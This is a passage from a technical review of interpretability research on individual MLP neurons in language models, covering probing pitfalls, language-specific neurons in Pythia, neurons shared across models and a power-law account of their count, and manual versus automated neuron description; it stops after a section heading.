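Two years before the Pythia study, *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) criticised the usual way of ranking neurons with probes. Researchers would rank the neurons using a trained probe, then judge the ranking by how well the same probe did with the top $k$ neurons. A good score could mean that the ranking was good, or that the probe was powerful enough to do well with almost any neurons.

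Antverg and Belinkov separated the effect of the classifier from that of the neuron ranking by giving each classifier the rankings produced by other methods. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual version of BERT. In about half of them, one classifier with random or deliberately reversed rankings could beat another that used its own best ranking. One of the classifiers did well partly by memorising which words had which labels.

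Gurnee and colleagues reply that a probe with very few neurons has little capacity to memorise, and that optimal sparse probing can prove that its choice of neurons is the best. The first point is convincing for single neurons, because one weight and a cut-off can do little to make up for a badly chosen neuron. The proof is less useful in practice, because it applied only to the 50 neurons per layer that survived an earlier filter, and the search often hit its one-minute limit before finishing. The comparison across sizes also used the faster method of repeated refitting, which can't prove that its choice is the best.

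The other criticism is that a neuron can carry information that the model doesn't use. Antverg and Belinkov found that the neuron rankings that worked best for probes weren't the best for changing a model's output. The usual check is ablation, which gave mixed results in Pythia. Removing a French neuron made the model worse at French, but removing single neurons for a person's gender or occupation, or for whether the person was alive, hardly affected its answers about those facts.

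A small effect from ablation doesn't prove that a neuron is unused. In most of their tests, Antverg and Belinkov could set about 400 of the 768 coordinates in an early layer of BERT to zero without changing its predictions. Shifting coordinates from their typical values for one grammatical category towards those for another had a larger effect. For Spanish gender, shifting 50 coordinates changed 37 per cent of predictions to a different form of the same word, whereas zeroing 50 changed none in this way. These tests changed coordinates of BERT's word representations, not MLP neurons, but ablation could also miss the role of MLP neurons that share a function.

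### The French neuron's effect at different sizes

Context neurons, which respond to a property of a whole passage such as its language, are the clearest concept neurons in Pythia. Gurnee and colleagues suggest why French might get its own neuron when "social security" doesn't. Phrases can share neurons because two of them can't end at the same token. But a model has to infer whether a passage is French from many small clues, which gives a graded signal that interference from other features would easily distort. Knowing that a passage is French also helps to predict almost every word of it, so this feature may be worth a whole neuron.

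Zeroing the neuron for Go code also made predictions worse for Go but barely affected predictions for other programming languages. Zeroing a French neuron had a much smaller effect in the largest model, which some researchers treat as a sign that monosemantic neurons decline as models grow. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) proposes that this decline is a key reason why larger models perform better.

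The fall from 8 per cent to 0.2 per cent isn't enough to support either claim. It roughly matches the growth in the number of neurons, so if each model spread its work evenly over its neurons, we would expect a fall of this size without any loss of selectivity. A fairer test would remove the same share of neurons from each model, or about 43 French neurons from the largest for each one removed from the smallest. If this also had little effect on the largest model, it would suggest that the model relies less on dedicated neurons for French.

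Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, give evidence that a neuron can detect a concept reliably while having little effect on the model's predictions. They followed a German neuron in Pythia-70M across checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The neuron distinguished German from English with an F1 of 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30. Replacing its activation with its average on English text raised the model's error on German by 0.4 per cent at checkpoint 20, but by over 10 per cent at checkpoint 100.

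The neuron already detected German well when it had almost no effect. Its effect grew as neurons in later layers that continue common German word sequences gradually came to depend on it. A difference in ablation effect between two model sizes could therefore come from later layers, even if the two models' French neurons are equally selective.

Quirke and colleagues also found 229 neurons that reached an F1 of at least 0.85 for German at some point in training, in a model with only 12,288 neurons. Removing most of them had no noticeable effect, and most of the early ones soon stopped detecting German. So even a small model can have many good detectors, few of which may matter. The count is probably high partly because telling German from English is easier than telling it from eight other languages.

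### Neurons chosen at random

Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, reused three of the Pythia datasets but reached a more pessimistic result. They picked 1,000 random neurons from each of six models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and measured how unusual each activation $z$ was for its neuron:

$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{S^2}$$

An activation $z$ scores $(z-\bar z)^2/S^2$, where $\bar z$ is the neuron's average activation and $S^2$ its variance, so an activation three standard deviations from the average scores 9. Each neuron's scores on the label with the highest average score, such as Python, were compared with its scores on all the text. The gap between the two distributions shrank as models grew, for natural languages, programming languages and document sources.

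A random sample can look worse in this way while the best Python neuron gets better. The test can also detect only the concepts it has labels for. If a larger model's extra neurons respond to rare diseases or minor historical figures, they will look unselective in a test about nine programming languages. Still, the result suggests that someone who picks neurons at random from a larger model is less likely to find one that stands out for these broad concepts.

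Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, dispute that there is a clear trend with size. They looked at a measure that Gurnee and colleagues calculated from each neuron's input weights and constant term, without running any text. In an idealised model, large weights and a very negative constant are signs of superposition. On this measure, Pythia-410M was more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-1B was less monosemantic than Pythia-1.4B. GPT-2 large and XL were more monosemantic than GPT-2 medium, but the larger GPT-Neo 2.7B was less monosemantic than all three.

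Yan and colleagues conclude that comparisons between models may be unreliable because training data and methods differ. That concern applies to GPT-Neo and GPT-2, but not to the Pythia models, whose training data are identical. The measure itself may be a bigger problem because, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, other causes could produce the same pattern of weights. It also can't be used on Llama models, which have no constant terms.

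### Tests on newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the full comparison on a newer model family, using one method to search for the same concepts across many sizes. Fedzechkina and colleagues used only Pythia and left newer families to future work.

Several recent studies look for language neurons in newer models, but they select a share of neurons set in advance, which makes it hard to compare models of different sizes. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) finds 269 French neurons in Llama 3.1 when it selects the top 1 per cent of neurons and 1,786 when it selects the top 5 per cent. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) selects about 1 per cent of MLP neurons. A larger model will have more language neurons under such a rule whether or not its neurons distinguish languages more clearly.

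*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) compares several series of models. Neurons exclusive to one language and neurons shared by several each make up roughly 0.3 per cent of all neurons, and the shared proportion is higher in newer models and in those with stronger multilingual ability. This suggests the reverse of splitting. If a model replaces separate French and Spanish neurons with one for both, its best F1 for French will fall even though it may handle French better. But the paper compares models by generation and ability, so its results don't isolate the effect of size.

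Many language neurons in current models respond to more than one language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found 27 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B specific to Chinese and 376 that responded to Chinese and at least one other language, most often Japanese. Most Chinese neurons in two smaller models from other families, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B, also responded to other languages. A probe for Chinese would give many of these neurons a mediocre score if its negative examples included Japanese, and a much better one if they didn't.

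## How the number and share of shared neurons change with model size

Researchers can also search for neurons without labelling concepts first. They train two or more models independently and look for neurons that respond to the same text in each, so the search isn't limited to concepts they thought to label. As models grow, the number of these shared neurons rises, but their share of all neurons falls. Both sides can cite this result, because the rising number fits the part of Olah's curve where interpretability improves, and the falling share fits the drop in explanation scores with size.

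### Five seeds of GPT-2

A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, each with a different seed.

They expected neurons that recur across seeds to be monosemantic, for two reasons. First, in toy networks, the features that reduce prediction error most tend to get their own neurons, and those features should be much the same in models trained on the same text. Second, if a neuron in one model mixes five unrelated features, another model probably has no neuron that mixes the same five.

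The team ran the models on 100 million tokens and calculated the correlation between each neuron in one copy and every neuron in the other four. A neuron's best match might look good just because there are so many candidates, so they also needed a baseline. They mixed the activations in each layer of the other model with a random rotation, which destroys any special role for single neurons, and looked for the best match again. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the difference, averaged over the other models $M$:

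$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_{j}\rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_{j}\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a rotated one. If a neuron's best matches average 0.80 before rotation and 0.25 afterward, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

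In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) counted as universal, compared with roughly 1,530 of 36,864 (4.16 per cent) in GPT-2 small. The larger model therefore had a smaller number and share of universal neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that universal neurons might become rarer with size, but left the question open because they had no larger models trained from several seeds.

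Their own results give a reason for doubt. Pythia-160M has exactly as many neurons as GPT-2 small, but only 1.26 per cent of them qualified, about a third of the share in GPT-2 small and almost the same as in GPT-2 medium. Size can't explain the difference between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small, but the two models also differ in training text and several design details, any of which might matter.

The cut-off of 0.5 is also arbitrary, and the share of neurons counted as universal depends heavily on it. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the search on five seeds of GPT-2 small, taken three-quarters of the way through training. They found that 11.3 per cent of neurons were universal with a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7 per cent with 0.5 and 2.4 per cent with 0.6.

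### Matching neurons across model families

Dravid and colleagues covered a much wider range of model sizes and matched neurons between models from different families. They call the shared neurons Rosetta Neurons, a name that *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid et al., 2023) introduced for units common to several vision models.

Different model families split text into different tokens, so their activations don't line up. Suppose one tokenizer splits "The unhappiness" into "The", "un" and "happiness", and another splits it into "The", "unhapp" and "iness". Dravid and colleagues use the underlying bytes to find the boundaries that both tokenizers share and keep only those, which leaves two spans, "The" and "unhappiness". They then average each neuron's activation over the tokens in each span, so a neuron that outputs 0 on "un" and 6 on "happiness" gets a 3 for "unhappiness".

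They then calculate the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other, and keep only mutual nearest neighbours, which are pairs where each neuron is the other's best match. For example, if neuron A1's best match is B7 but B7's best match is A4, they don't count A1 and B7 as a pair.

This rule has no minimum correlation, so two neurons with a correlation of only 0.3 count as shared if neither has a better partner. Partly for this reason, Dravid and colleagues found that 8.6 per cent of neurons in Pythia-160M matched a neuron in another seed. That is about seven times the share Gurnee and colleagues found, so only trends within each study are comparable.

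The main experiment used 21 combinations of two or three models of similar size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from about 100 million to about 30 billion parameters. Dravid and colleagues ran them on 10 million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. The number of shared neurons grew as a power law, in proportion to $N^\alpha$, where $N$ is the number of neurons and $\alpha$ was between 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so their share is about 60 per cent lower. When the team also counted pairs that were only among each other's top few matches, the number of shared neurons rose but the exponents barely changed.

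A larger model has more candidate neurons, so it might produce more matches by chance. When Dravid and colleagues matched untrained networks of different sizes, with random weights, the power law did not appear. They also shuffled the text positions of one trained model before matching, so that each neuron's response to one word was compared with the other model's responses to an unrelated word. This left every neuron's range of activations unchanged, but only 20 to 100 matches remained, and their number did not grow consistently with model size.

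These tests make chance an unlikely explanation for the trend, but they don't establish that every match is meaningful. Two mixed neurons could still match because both respond slightly more strongly to rare words or to the start of a passage, and shuffling would destroy that match along with the meaningful ones.

### Pythia at five sizes

Larger models have often trained on more text, which could explain the growth in shared neurons. To separate the effect of size from that of training text, Dravid and colleagues matched two seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes. Several seeds exist at these sizes because van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025) trained nine extra copies of each model, changing both the starting weights and how the text was packed into batches. The last column is calculated from the counts.

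| Parameters | Neurons | Shared after 2 billion tokens | Shared after 300 billion tokens | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 254 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 630 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 417 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 5,192 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 9,770 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The largest model has 32 times as many neurons as the smallest but only ten times as many shared neurons, so shared neurons fall from about 17 to about 5 per cent of the total.

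Every Pythia model trains on about two million tokens per step, so models at the same step have trained on the same amount of text. From about 52 billion tokens onwards, the exponent stays at 0.68 or 0.69, and the count at any one size changes little. The amount of training text therefore can't explain why the count grows with model size in these models.

Early in training, the share instead rises slightly with model size, with an exponent of 1.11 after 2 billion tokens. The 410-million-parameter model has almost twice as many shared neurons at that point as at the end of training. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models trained from different seeds also give the most similar answers to multiple-choice questions around this stage. They cite earlier work in which models early in training relied mainly on how common each word was. Perhaps models trained from different seeds at first share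 many neurons for these simple patterns, then replace them with neurons that differ between seeds.

The final trend is clear, but it comes from only one pair of seeds per size. The choice of pair could affect the result, since van der Wal and colleagues identified two outliers with sudden jumps in training error among the ten runs at 410 million parameters. Growth may also slow as models get larger. The exponent calculated from the counts is 0.78 between 14 and 70 million parameters and 0.58 between 70 and 410 million. Above 410 million parameters, the evidence comes only from pairs of models that differ in more than their seed.

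Pythia-160M shares 2,672 neurons with GPT-2 small, a model from a different family. This is about 85% of the 3,156 neurons shared by two seeds of Pythia-160M. Whether a neuron recurs therefore seems to depend mostly on factors other than training text and model design.

### Deriving the power law

Dravid and colleagues explain the exponent with a mathematical model in which features compete for a limited supply of clean neurons. Rank the features of text by how much they matter for prediction, from $r = 1$ downwards, and suppose that importance follows a power law:

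$$w_r = C\,r^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1$$

If $\beta$ is 2, the tenth feature is worth a hundredth as much as the first.

Next, for each feature, find the neuron that isolates it best. The isolation score compares that feature's part of the neuron's variance with everything else in it:

$$s_r = \frac{W_r^2}{\sigma^2 + \sum_{k\neq r} W_k^2}$$

$W_r^2$ is the variance from feature $r$, the sum covers all other features, and $\sigma^2$ is a fixed amount of noise. If French text accounts for 6 units of a neuron's variance, other features for 1 and noise for 1, the isolation score for French is 3.

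Cleaner neurons bring diminishing returns. Reading the feature from the neuron leaves $1/(1+s_r)$ of the original uncertainty about the feature. Raising $s_r$ from 0 to 1 removes half of that original uncertainty, but raising it from 1 to 2 removes only another sixth. The information gained is proportional to $\log(1+s_r)$.

Isolation is also limited. The total variance of a layer's activations grows roughly in proportion to its number of neurons, and every neuron has some noise, so the isolation scores can add up to no more than a constant times $N$. The best use of the neurons makes the total benefit

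$$w_1\log(1+s_1) + w_2\log(1+s_2) + \cdots$$

as large as possible while keeping $s_1 + s_2 + \cdots$ at or below $\kappa N$, where $\kappa$ is that constant.

At the optimum, a little extra isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any. Otherwise, moving some from one feature to another would improve the total. The value of a little extra isolation is the derivative of $w_r\log(1+s_r)$, so for some constant $\lambda$,

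$$\frac{C\,r^{-\beta}}{1+s_r} = \lambda$$

Let $r_0$ be the rank at which isolation reaches zero. Setting $s_r = 0$ there gives $\lambda = C\,r_0^{-\beta}$, and therefore

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0, \qquad s_r = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

The budget determines $r_0$. On a continuous scale of ranks, the total isolation is the area under this curve from rank 1 to $r_0$. The optimum uses up the whole budget, so

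$$\frac{r_0^{\beta} - \beta r_0}{\beta-1} + 1 = \kappa N$$

Because $\beta$ is greater than 1, the term $r_0^\beta$ dominates when $r_0$ is large, so $r_0$ grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$. Finally, suppose that a feature produces a shared neuron when its isolation is at least some threshold $\tau$ above 1. The last feature to qualify has rank

$$r_\tau = r_0\,(1+\tau)^{-1/\beta} \propto N^{1/\beta}$$

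The threshold has to be above 1 so that no neuron counts for more than one feature, since two features can't both account for more than half of one neuron's variance.

For example, with $\beta = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$, the budget equation reduces to $N = (r_0-1)^2$. A model with 10,000 neurons then has $r_0 = 101$, and about 50 features meet a threshold of 3. A model with a million neurons has $r_0 = 1{,}001$, and about 500 features meet the same threshold. The larger model has a hundred times as many neurons but only ten times as many shared ones, so their share of all neurons falls from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent.

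Isolation matters for matching because each model adds its own interference to the shared feature. If the interference in the two models is unrelated, the correlation between their neurons for a feature is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+1/s)(1+1/s')}}$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the feature's isolation scores in the two models. Scores of 3 in both give a correlation of 0.75, and scores of 1 give 0.5.

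### The assumptions behind the exponent

Whether the share falls depends mainly on how steep the importance curve is. If $\beta$ were below 1, the same calculation would give an $r_0$ proportional to $N$, and the share would stay constant. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 imply that $\beta$ is between about 1.4 and 2.

Other estimates of this exponent are lower. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), which set out the quantization hypothesis, inferred an exponent of 1.08 for how fast the use of a model's skills falls with rank, using the fall in prediction error with model size. Clustering the skills directly gave about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. In the calculation above, these values would make the number of shared neurons grow as $N^{0.93}$ or $N^{0.81}$, so the share would fall much more slowly than it does.

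This mismatch doesn't refute the account, because importance and frequency of use are different quantities, and the uncertainty on the second estimate just reaches the lower end of the required range. The first estimate may not apply, since *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* found that under strong superposition, error follows a power law regardless of the feature frequencies. But nobody has measured $\beta$ separately and used it to predict the number of shared neurons.

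The exponent also depends on the assumption that the benefit of isolation is logarithmic. If the benefit diminished faster, the optimum would spread isolation over more features, and the count would grow faster for the same $\beta$. The exponent depends too on the budget growing in proportion to $N$, which might not hold exactly.

The derivation also assumes that features always outnumber neurons. This is the disputed claim about crowding, so the model can't be used as evidence for it. If the number of useful features stopped growing, a large enough network could isolate all of them.

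Dravid and colleagues tested part of the argument with artificial activations. They gave synthetic neurons the isolation scores that the theory predicts, ran the matching procedure and recovered the expected exponents for six values of $\beta$ between 1.5 and 3. This is good evidence that mutual matching can detect such a pattern, but not that training produces it, because the researchers built the pattern into the synthetic neurons. They say that deriving the law from the training process remains future work.

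At least one model family, the DINOv3 vision models, doesn't follow the law. Its number of shared neurons didn't grow consistently with size, although its predecessor DINOv2 fitted the trend. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps its internal representations similar to those from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how features are arranged across neurons. If so, the number of shared neurons depends on the training objective as well as on size.

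### Cleaner shared neurons and a mixed remainder

The same calculation predicts that the shared neurons become cleaner as their share falls. In the example, the tenth most important feature has an isolation score of 101 in the smaller model and about 10,000 in the larger one. The eightieth has a score of 0.6 in the smaller model, which is too low to count, and 156 in the larger one. A feature at rank 5,000 scores zero in both, as do most features, because the calculation assumes that there are more features than neurons. Dravid and colleagues call the growing gap between the features whose scores rise and those that stay at zero the Neuron Polarization Effect.

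To look for it in language models, they measured how narrowly each neuron's output weights target particular words. They compared those weights with the output vector of every token in the vocabulary and calculated the excess kurtosis of the resulting scores $z_i$:

$$K = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}\left(\frac{z_i - \bar z}{\sigma_z}\right)^4 - 3$$

$V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $\bar z$ and $\sigma_z$ are the average and standard deviation of the scores. Kurtosis is high when a few scores are extreme and the rest are close to average. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, a neuron that raises ten tokens equally and leaves the others unchanged has an excess kurtosis of about 995. A neuron that raises half of the tokens and lowers the other half by the same amount has an excess kurtosis of −2.

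In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average kurtosis of shared neurons rose with model size. In Pythia, the average for the other neurons stayed near zero. This agrees with the prediction, though a few neurons with very large values could raise the average even if the typical shared neuron changed little.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) gives some support for using kurtosis in this way. It compares neurons that earlier researchers had linked to specific concepts in two 7-billion-parameter models with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of the random ones in one model and 95 per cent in the other. But the earlier researchers had chosen those neurons partly by the words they promote, so a measure based on promoted words was likely to favour them.

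Kurtosis also measures only a neuron's direct effect on the output. A French neuron in an early layer might work almost entirely through later neurons, as the German neuron in Pythia-70M largely does, and have a kurtosis near zero. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that promotes tokens beginning with a space and suppresses the rest, which is simple to describe but affects far too many tokens to have high kurtosis. A neuron that promotes a single word could have the highest kurtosis of all without representing anything abstract.

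Dravid and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the input side, using the kurtosis of the value that enters each neuron's nonlinearity. Kurtosis is high for a neuron that is usually inactive but occasionally activates strongly. In Pythia, it rose with model size for shared neurons and stayed flat or fell slightly for the other neurons. This result is more relevant to concept neurons because it doesn't depend on output words, but a neuron that responds to one rare word would also have high kurtosis.

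In vision models, the team asked GPT-5.4 whether each neuron's top 20 images had a single feature in common. The proportion of shared neurons that passed this test rose with model size, while the proportion of other neurons that passed fell. To check GPT-5.4's judgments, the team had it predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

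Shared neurons also appear to be useful to the model. Dravid and colleagues set all 2,672 neurons that Pythia-160M shares with GPT-2 small to zero, which made its predictions sharply worse. Zeroing the same number of other neurons in the same layers did much less damage. Nandan and colleagues report a more extreme contrast in GPT-2 small, where removing all the non-universal neurons barely changed the predictions. That would mean about 94 per cent of the model's MLP neurons contribute almost nothing to its predictions, which is hard to believe, so Dravid and colleagues' comparison of equal numbers of neurons is better evidence.

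### More neurons for code and mathematics

If larger models isolate features further down the ranking, their shared neurons should include more specialised ones. Dravid and colleagues took the 20 passages that activated each shared neuron most strongly and sorted them by the type of document they came from. They divided each type's share of these passages by its share of the tokens in the text. For example, code makes up 12 per cent of the tokens, so if 24 per cent of the top passages were code, the ratio would be 2.

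As Pythia models grew, the ratios for code and mathematics rose, while those for general prose and conversation fell. Qwen2.5 showed a similar shift towards code and mathematics. Random samples of unshared neurons showed no such trend in either family. All Pythia models are trained on the same text, so the trend in Pythia is not due to larger models being trained on more code.

This fits the theory, but document type is a rough guide to what a neuron detects. A neuron for semicolons or indentation would have most of its top passages in code, and a neuron for the digit 7 might have many in mathematics. The shift could therefore come partly from token-level neurons for symbols common in those documents.

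The team also tested one specialised neuron in detail. They had a language model label neurons in Pythia-6.9B based on the passages in the Pile that activated them most, then chose the shared neuron with the strongest activations among those labelled JavaScript. For comparison, they used the same rule to choose an unshared neuron from the same layer.

They then switched to CodeSearchNet, a dataset of functions in six programming languages. JavaScript makes up about 6 per cent of its tokens. For each neuron, they ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and selected from the top until they had as many tokens as the JavaScript part. The last column gives the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of GPT-2 XL on new JavaScript after further training on each selection.

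| Selection method | F1 for JavaScript | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Unshared neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Shared neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True JavaScript labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

Without further training, the perplexity was 6.73. Asking Pythia-6.9B to name each function's language also reached an F1 of 0.98. Using the neuron took half the time because it is in the middle of the network, so the later layers don't have to run. A standard method that compares short word sequences with known JavaScript examples reached an F1 of 0.83.

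This neuron is a convincing concept neuron by the standard applied to "return" in Go. It picked out nearly all of some 58,000 functions that do many different things, so it can't depend on one unusual word. It can't depend on the keyword "function" either, because PHP uses that too. The unshared neuron's low score is less informative, because that neuron responds to web programming in general, including PHP, and may be a reasonable neuron for that broader concept. One neuron of each kind is also too few to tell how shared and unshared neurons compare on average, or whether JavaScript neurons improve with size.

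### Are shared neurons concept neurons?

Many shared neurons are not concept neurons. The most common kind that Gurnee and colleagues found responds to one word or part of a word. They also found neurons for 18 letters of the alphabet, neurons that fire when the previous token contains a comma, neurons that track position in the text, and 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a passage. Many others do respond to concepts, including medical writing, text in languages other than English, and places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. Some of the examples from Dravid and colleagues also respond to superficial features. The top passages for shared neurons in their smallest models include Facebook links and the dates on online comments.

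Nobody has counted what fraction of shared neurons are concept neurons at each model size, so the number of concept neurons could grow faster or slower than the number of shared ones. In the Pythia table, the share of neurons that are shared falls from 16.8 to 5.3 per cent as the models grow. If nearly all concept neurons are shared, the fraction of shared neurons that are concept neurons would have to more than triple for concept neurons to keep a constant share of the whole model. Their number would rise as long as that fraction fell by less than a factor of ten. A growing number of concept neurons is therefore much more plausible than a growing share.

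Depth gives only a rough indication of what the shared neurons do. Gurnee and colleagues found single-word neurons mostly in the first two layers. Dravid and colleagues found shared neurons at many depths, with no consistent pattern across model sizes, but those in Pythia-6.9B were concentrated in early layers. A large part of that model's shared neurons may therefore be single-word neurons, though the JavaScript neuron is also among them.

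A more selective neuron isn't necessarily a clearer one. Dravid and colleagues point out that a neuron that responds to both cats and dogs is monosemantic if the feature is mammals, but polysemantic if the features are species. If it splits into one neuron for cats and one for dogs, selectivity rises but the mammal neuron is gone. They therefore treat their measures as evidence of a trend between groups of neurons, not as a test of whether any particular neuron is monosemantic.

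One-to-one matching also misses some concept neurons. If one model has a broad neuron for capitals and the other has split it into specialised neurons, at most one of those can pair with the broad one. The same happens when one model has several near-duplicates of a neuron and the other has only one. If splitting and duplication become more common as models grow, the matching rule causes part of the fall in the share of shared neurons.

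A count of shared neurons leaves out concepts that are spread over many neurons. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains one set of sparse features for several language models. The best matches between single residual-stream coordinates in different models had a median correlation of only 0.14, but a linear map that used all the coordinates reconstructed about 61 per cent of the variation in another model's residual stream, and the shared features reconstructed about 73 per cent. Residual-stream coordinates have no privileged basis, so they should match worse than MLP neurons do. Still, the results show that two models can have a great deal in common that a search for matching units would miss.

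## Do people and automated searches find the same neurons?

Matching neurons across models produces a list of candidates but doesn't show what each one responds to. Researchers can find out by reading examples or by using a language model. When people and language models describe the same neuron from the same passages, their descriptions score about equally well. They may still find different sets of concept neurons, because a person chooses which neurons to examine and can invent new tests, while an automated search usually covers every neuron and runs the same test on each.

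### Searching by hand

A manual search usually starts with a neuron's top-activating examples. In *NeuronScope*, for example, those for neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B include Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Cookeville, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono. A person who knows these places will notice that they are all American university towns, which gives them a hypothesis to test.

The researcher would next write sentences that could prove the hypothesis wrong. "It rained all week in Corvallis" tests whether the neuron activates without a mention of a university. A sentence about a small American town without a university tests whether it activates for any small American town, and one about Heidelberg tests whether it activates for university towns in other countries. The researcher would then look at text from other sources, and at weaker activations as well as the strongest ones.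 Ablating the neuron would show whether the model gets worse at predicting text about these towns but not other text.

This flexibility helps with neurons that depend on context in ways nobody planned to test. Pythia's "return" neuron would have looked like a keyword detector if nobody had compared programming languages, and the role of the Llama neuron for sums ending in 7 became clear only in a test on addition.

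Describing neurons by hand is slow. An annotator for Choi and colleagues spent about 3.6 minutes per neuron writing and revising descriptions. At that rate, describing all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would take about 27,500 hours, not including time spent testing counterexamples.

People therefore read about only a tiny part of a large model, and writers tend to choose striking neurons. This can distort comparisons between model sizes. Suppose one neuron in 100,000 is striking enough to write about, whatever the size of the model. Pythia-70M, with 12,288 neurons, would probably have none, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model, with 524,288, would have about five. Someone who collected published examples might conclude that such neurons appear only in larger models, even though the underlying rate is the same.

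### The interpretability illusion

Even a clear pattern in a neuron's top examples can mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single units in BERT. Among questions from Quora, unit 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and its top sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

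To see how common this was, the team asked pairs of annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators didn't know whether a set contained a unit's top examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top examples, compared with 14 per cent of the random sets. The patterns were therefore real, but they changed with the text, and each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

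Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space of possible vectors, and similar sentences sit close together within that region. The datasets are like four towns on a map, each with its own neighbourhoods. The houses furthest north-east in any one town are probably close together and have a lot in common, but you would learn little about the direction north-east from what they share. In the same way, the sentences that score highest on a unit may share a topic simply because they are close together.

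The annotators also contributed to the illusion. In 38 per cent of the random sets, one annotator found a pattern and the other didn't. Of the six annotators, the one who reported the fewest patterns averaged 0.56 per set and the one who reported the most averaged 1.6, so two people searching the same model by hand could count very different numbers of readable neurons.

However, the experiment tested coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a marker at the start of each sentence, not MLP neurons, so it doesn't show that MLP neurons mislead people in this way. Random mixtures of these coordinates did just as well as single ones, with patterns in 82 per cent of sets. A monosemantic MLP neuron should show the same pattern in any text that contains its feature. A polysemantic neuron could still produce the illusion if each dataset contained only one of its features.

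*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studied may avoid this problem. Each promotes one particular next token, and such neurons are more likely to behave consistently than neurons in general. The top examples for each neuron also came from at least two parts of the Pile. But the paper acknowledges that a neuron could still reach its highest activations in only one kind of text.

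### Neuron graphs

Automated methods since 2023 have changed different parts of the search. The OpenAI pipeline wrote one short description per neuron and scored it by using it to simulate the neuron's activations. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) replaced the description with a graph of the words that activate a neuron and the earlier words required for it to activate.

Suppose a neuron fires on "security" in the sentence "She went to the office to ask about social security". The method first shortens the passage, keeping only enough words before "security" to preserve at least half of the activation. This might leave "social security". It then replaces each remaining word with padding to see which ones matter. If "social" matters, the method uses a small language model to generate substitutes, such as "national" or "public", and keeps those that preserve at least half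 of the activation. It combines the results from several passages into the graph, which can be used to predict where the neuron will fire in new text.

Foote and colleagues tested this on all 18,432 neurons of a six-layer transformer with a nonlinearity designed to encourage monosemantic neurons. For each neuron, they built a graph from ten of its top 20 examples and tested it on the other ten. The graphs' average F1 was 0.68 in the first layer and 0.37 in the last, compared with 0.53 and 0.27 for a list of every word that had activated the neuron.

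Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to neurons in later layers, which respond to more abstract concepts through a wider range of words. A graph can match only the exact tokens it contains, so the graph for even a perfect French neuron would score badly if the test passages used new French words. The method therefore works better for token-level neurons than for concept neurons. They expect the problem to grow in larger models, so lower graph scores in those models could be a sign of more abstract neurons.

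Graphs make it possible to search for a type of behaviour. By looking for graphs in which the same token appeared both as context and as a trigger, the team found a neuron that seems to respond to almost any repeated sequence of tokens. Manual search should excel at finding this kind of odd, context-dependent neuron, but a person would have had to read through thousands of neurons to find it. Instead, a person thought of the behaviour and wrote the query. The study did not compare its graphs with human descriptions.

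### Many attempts at one description

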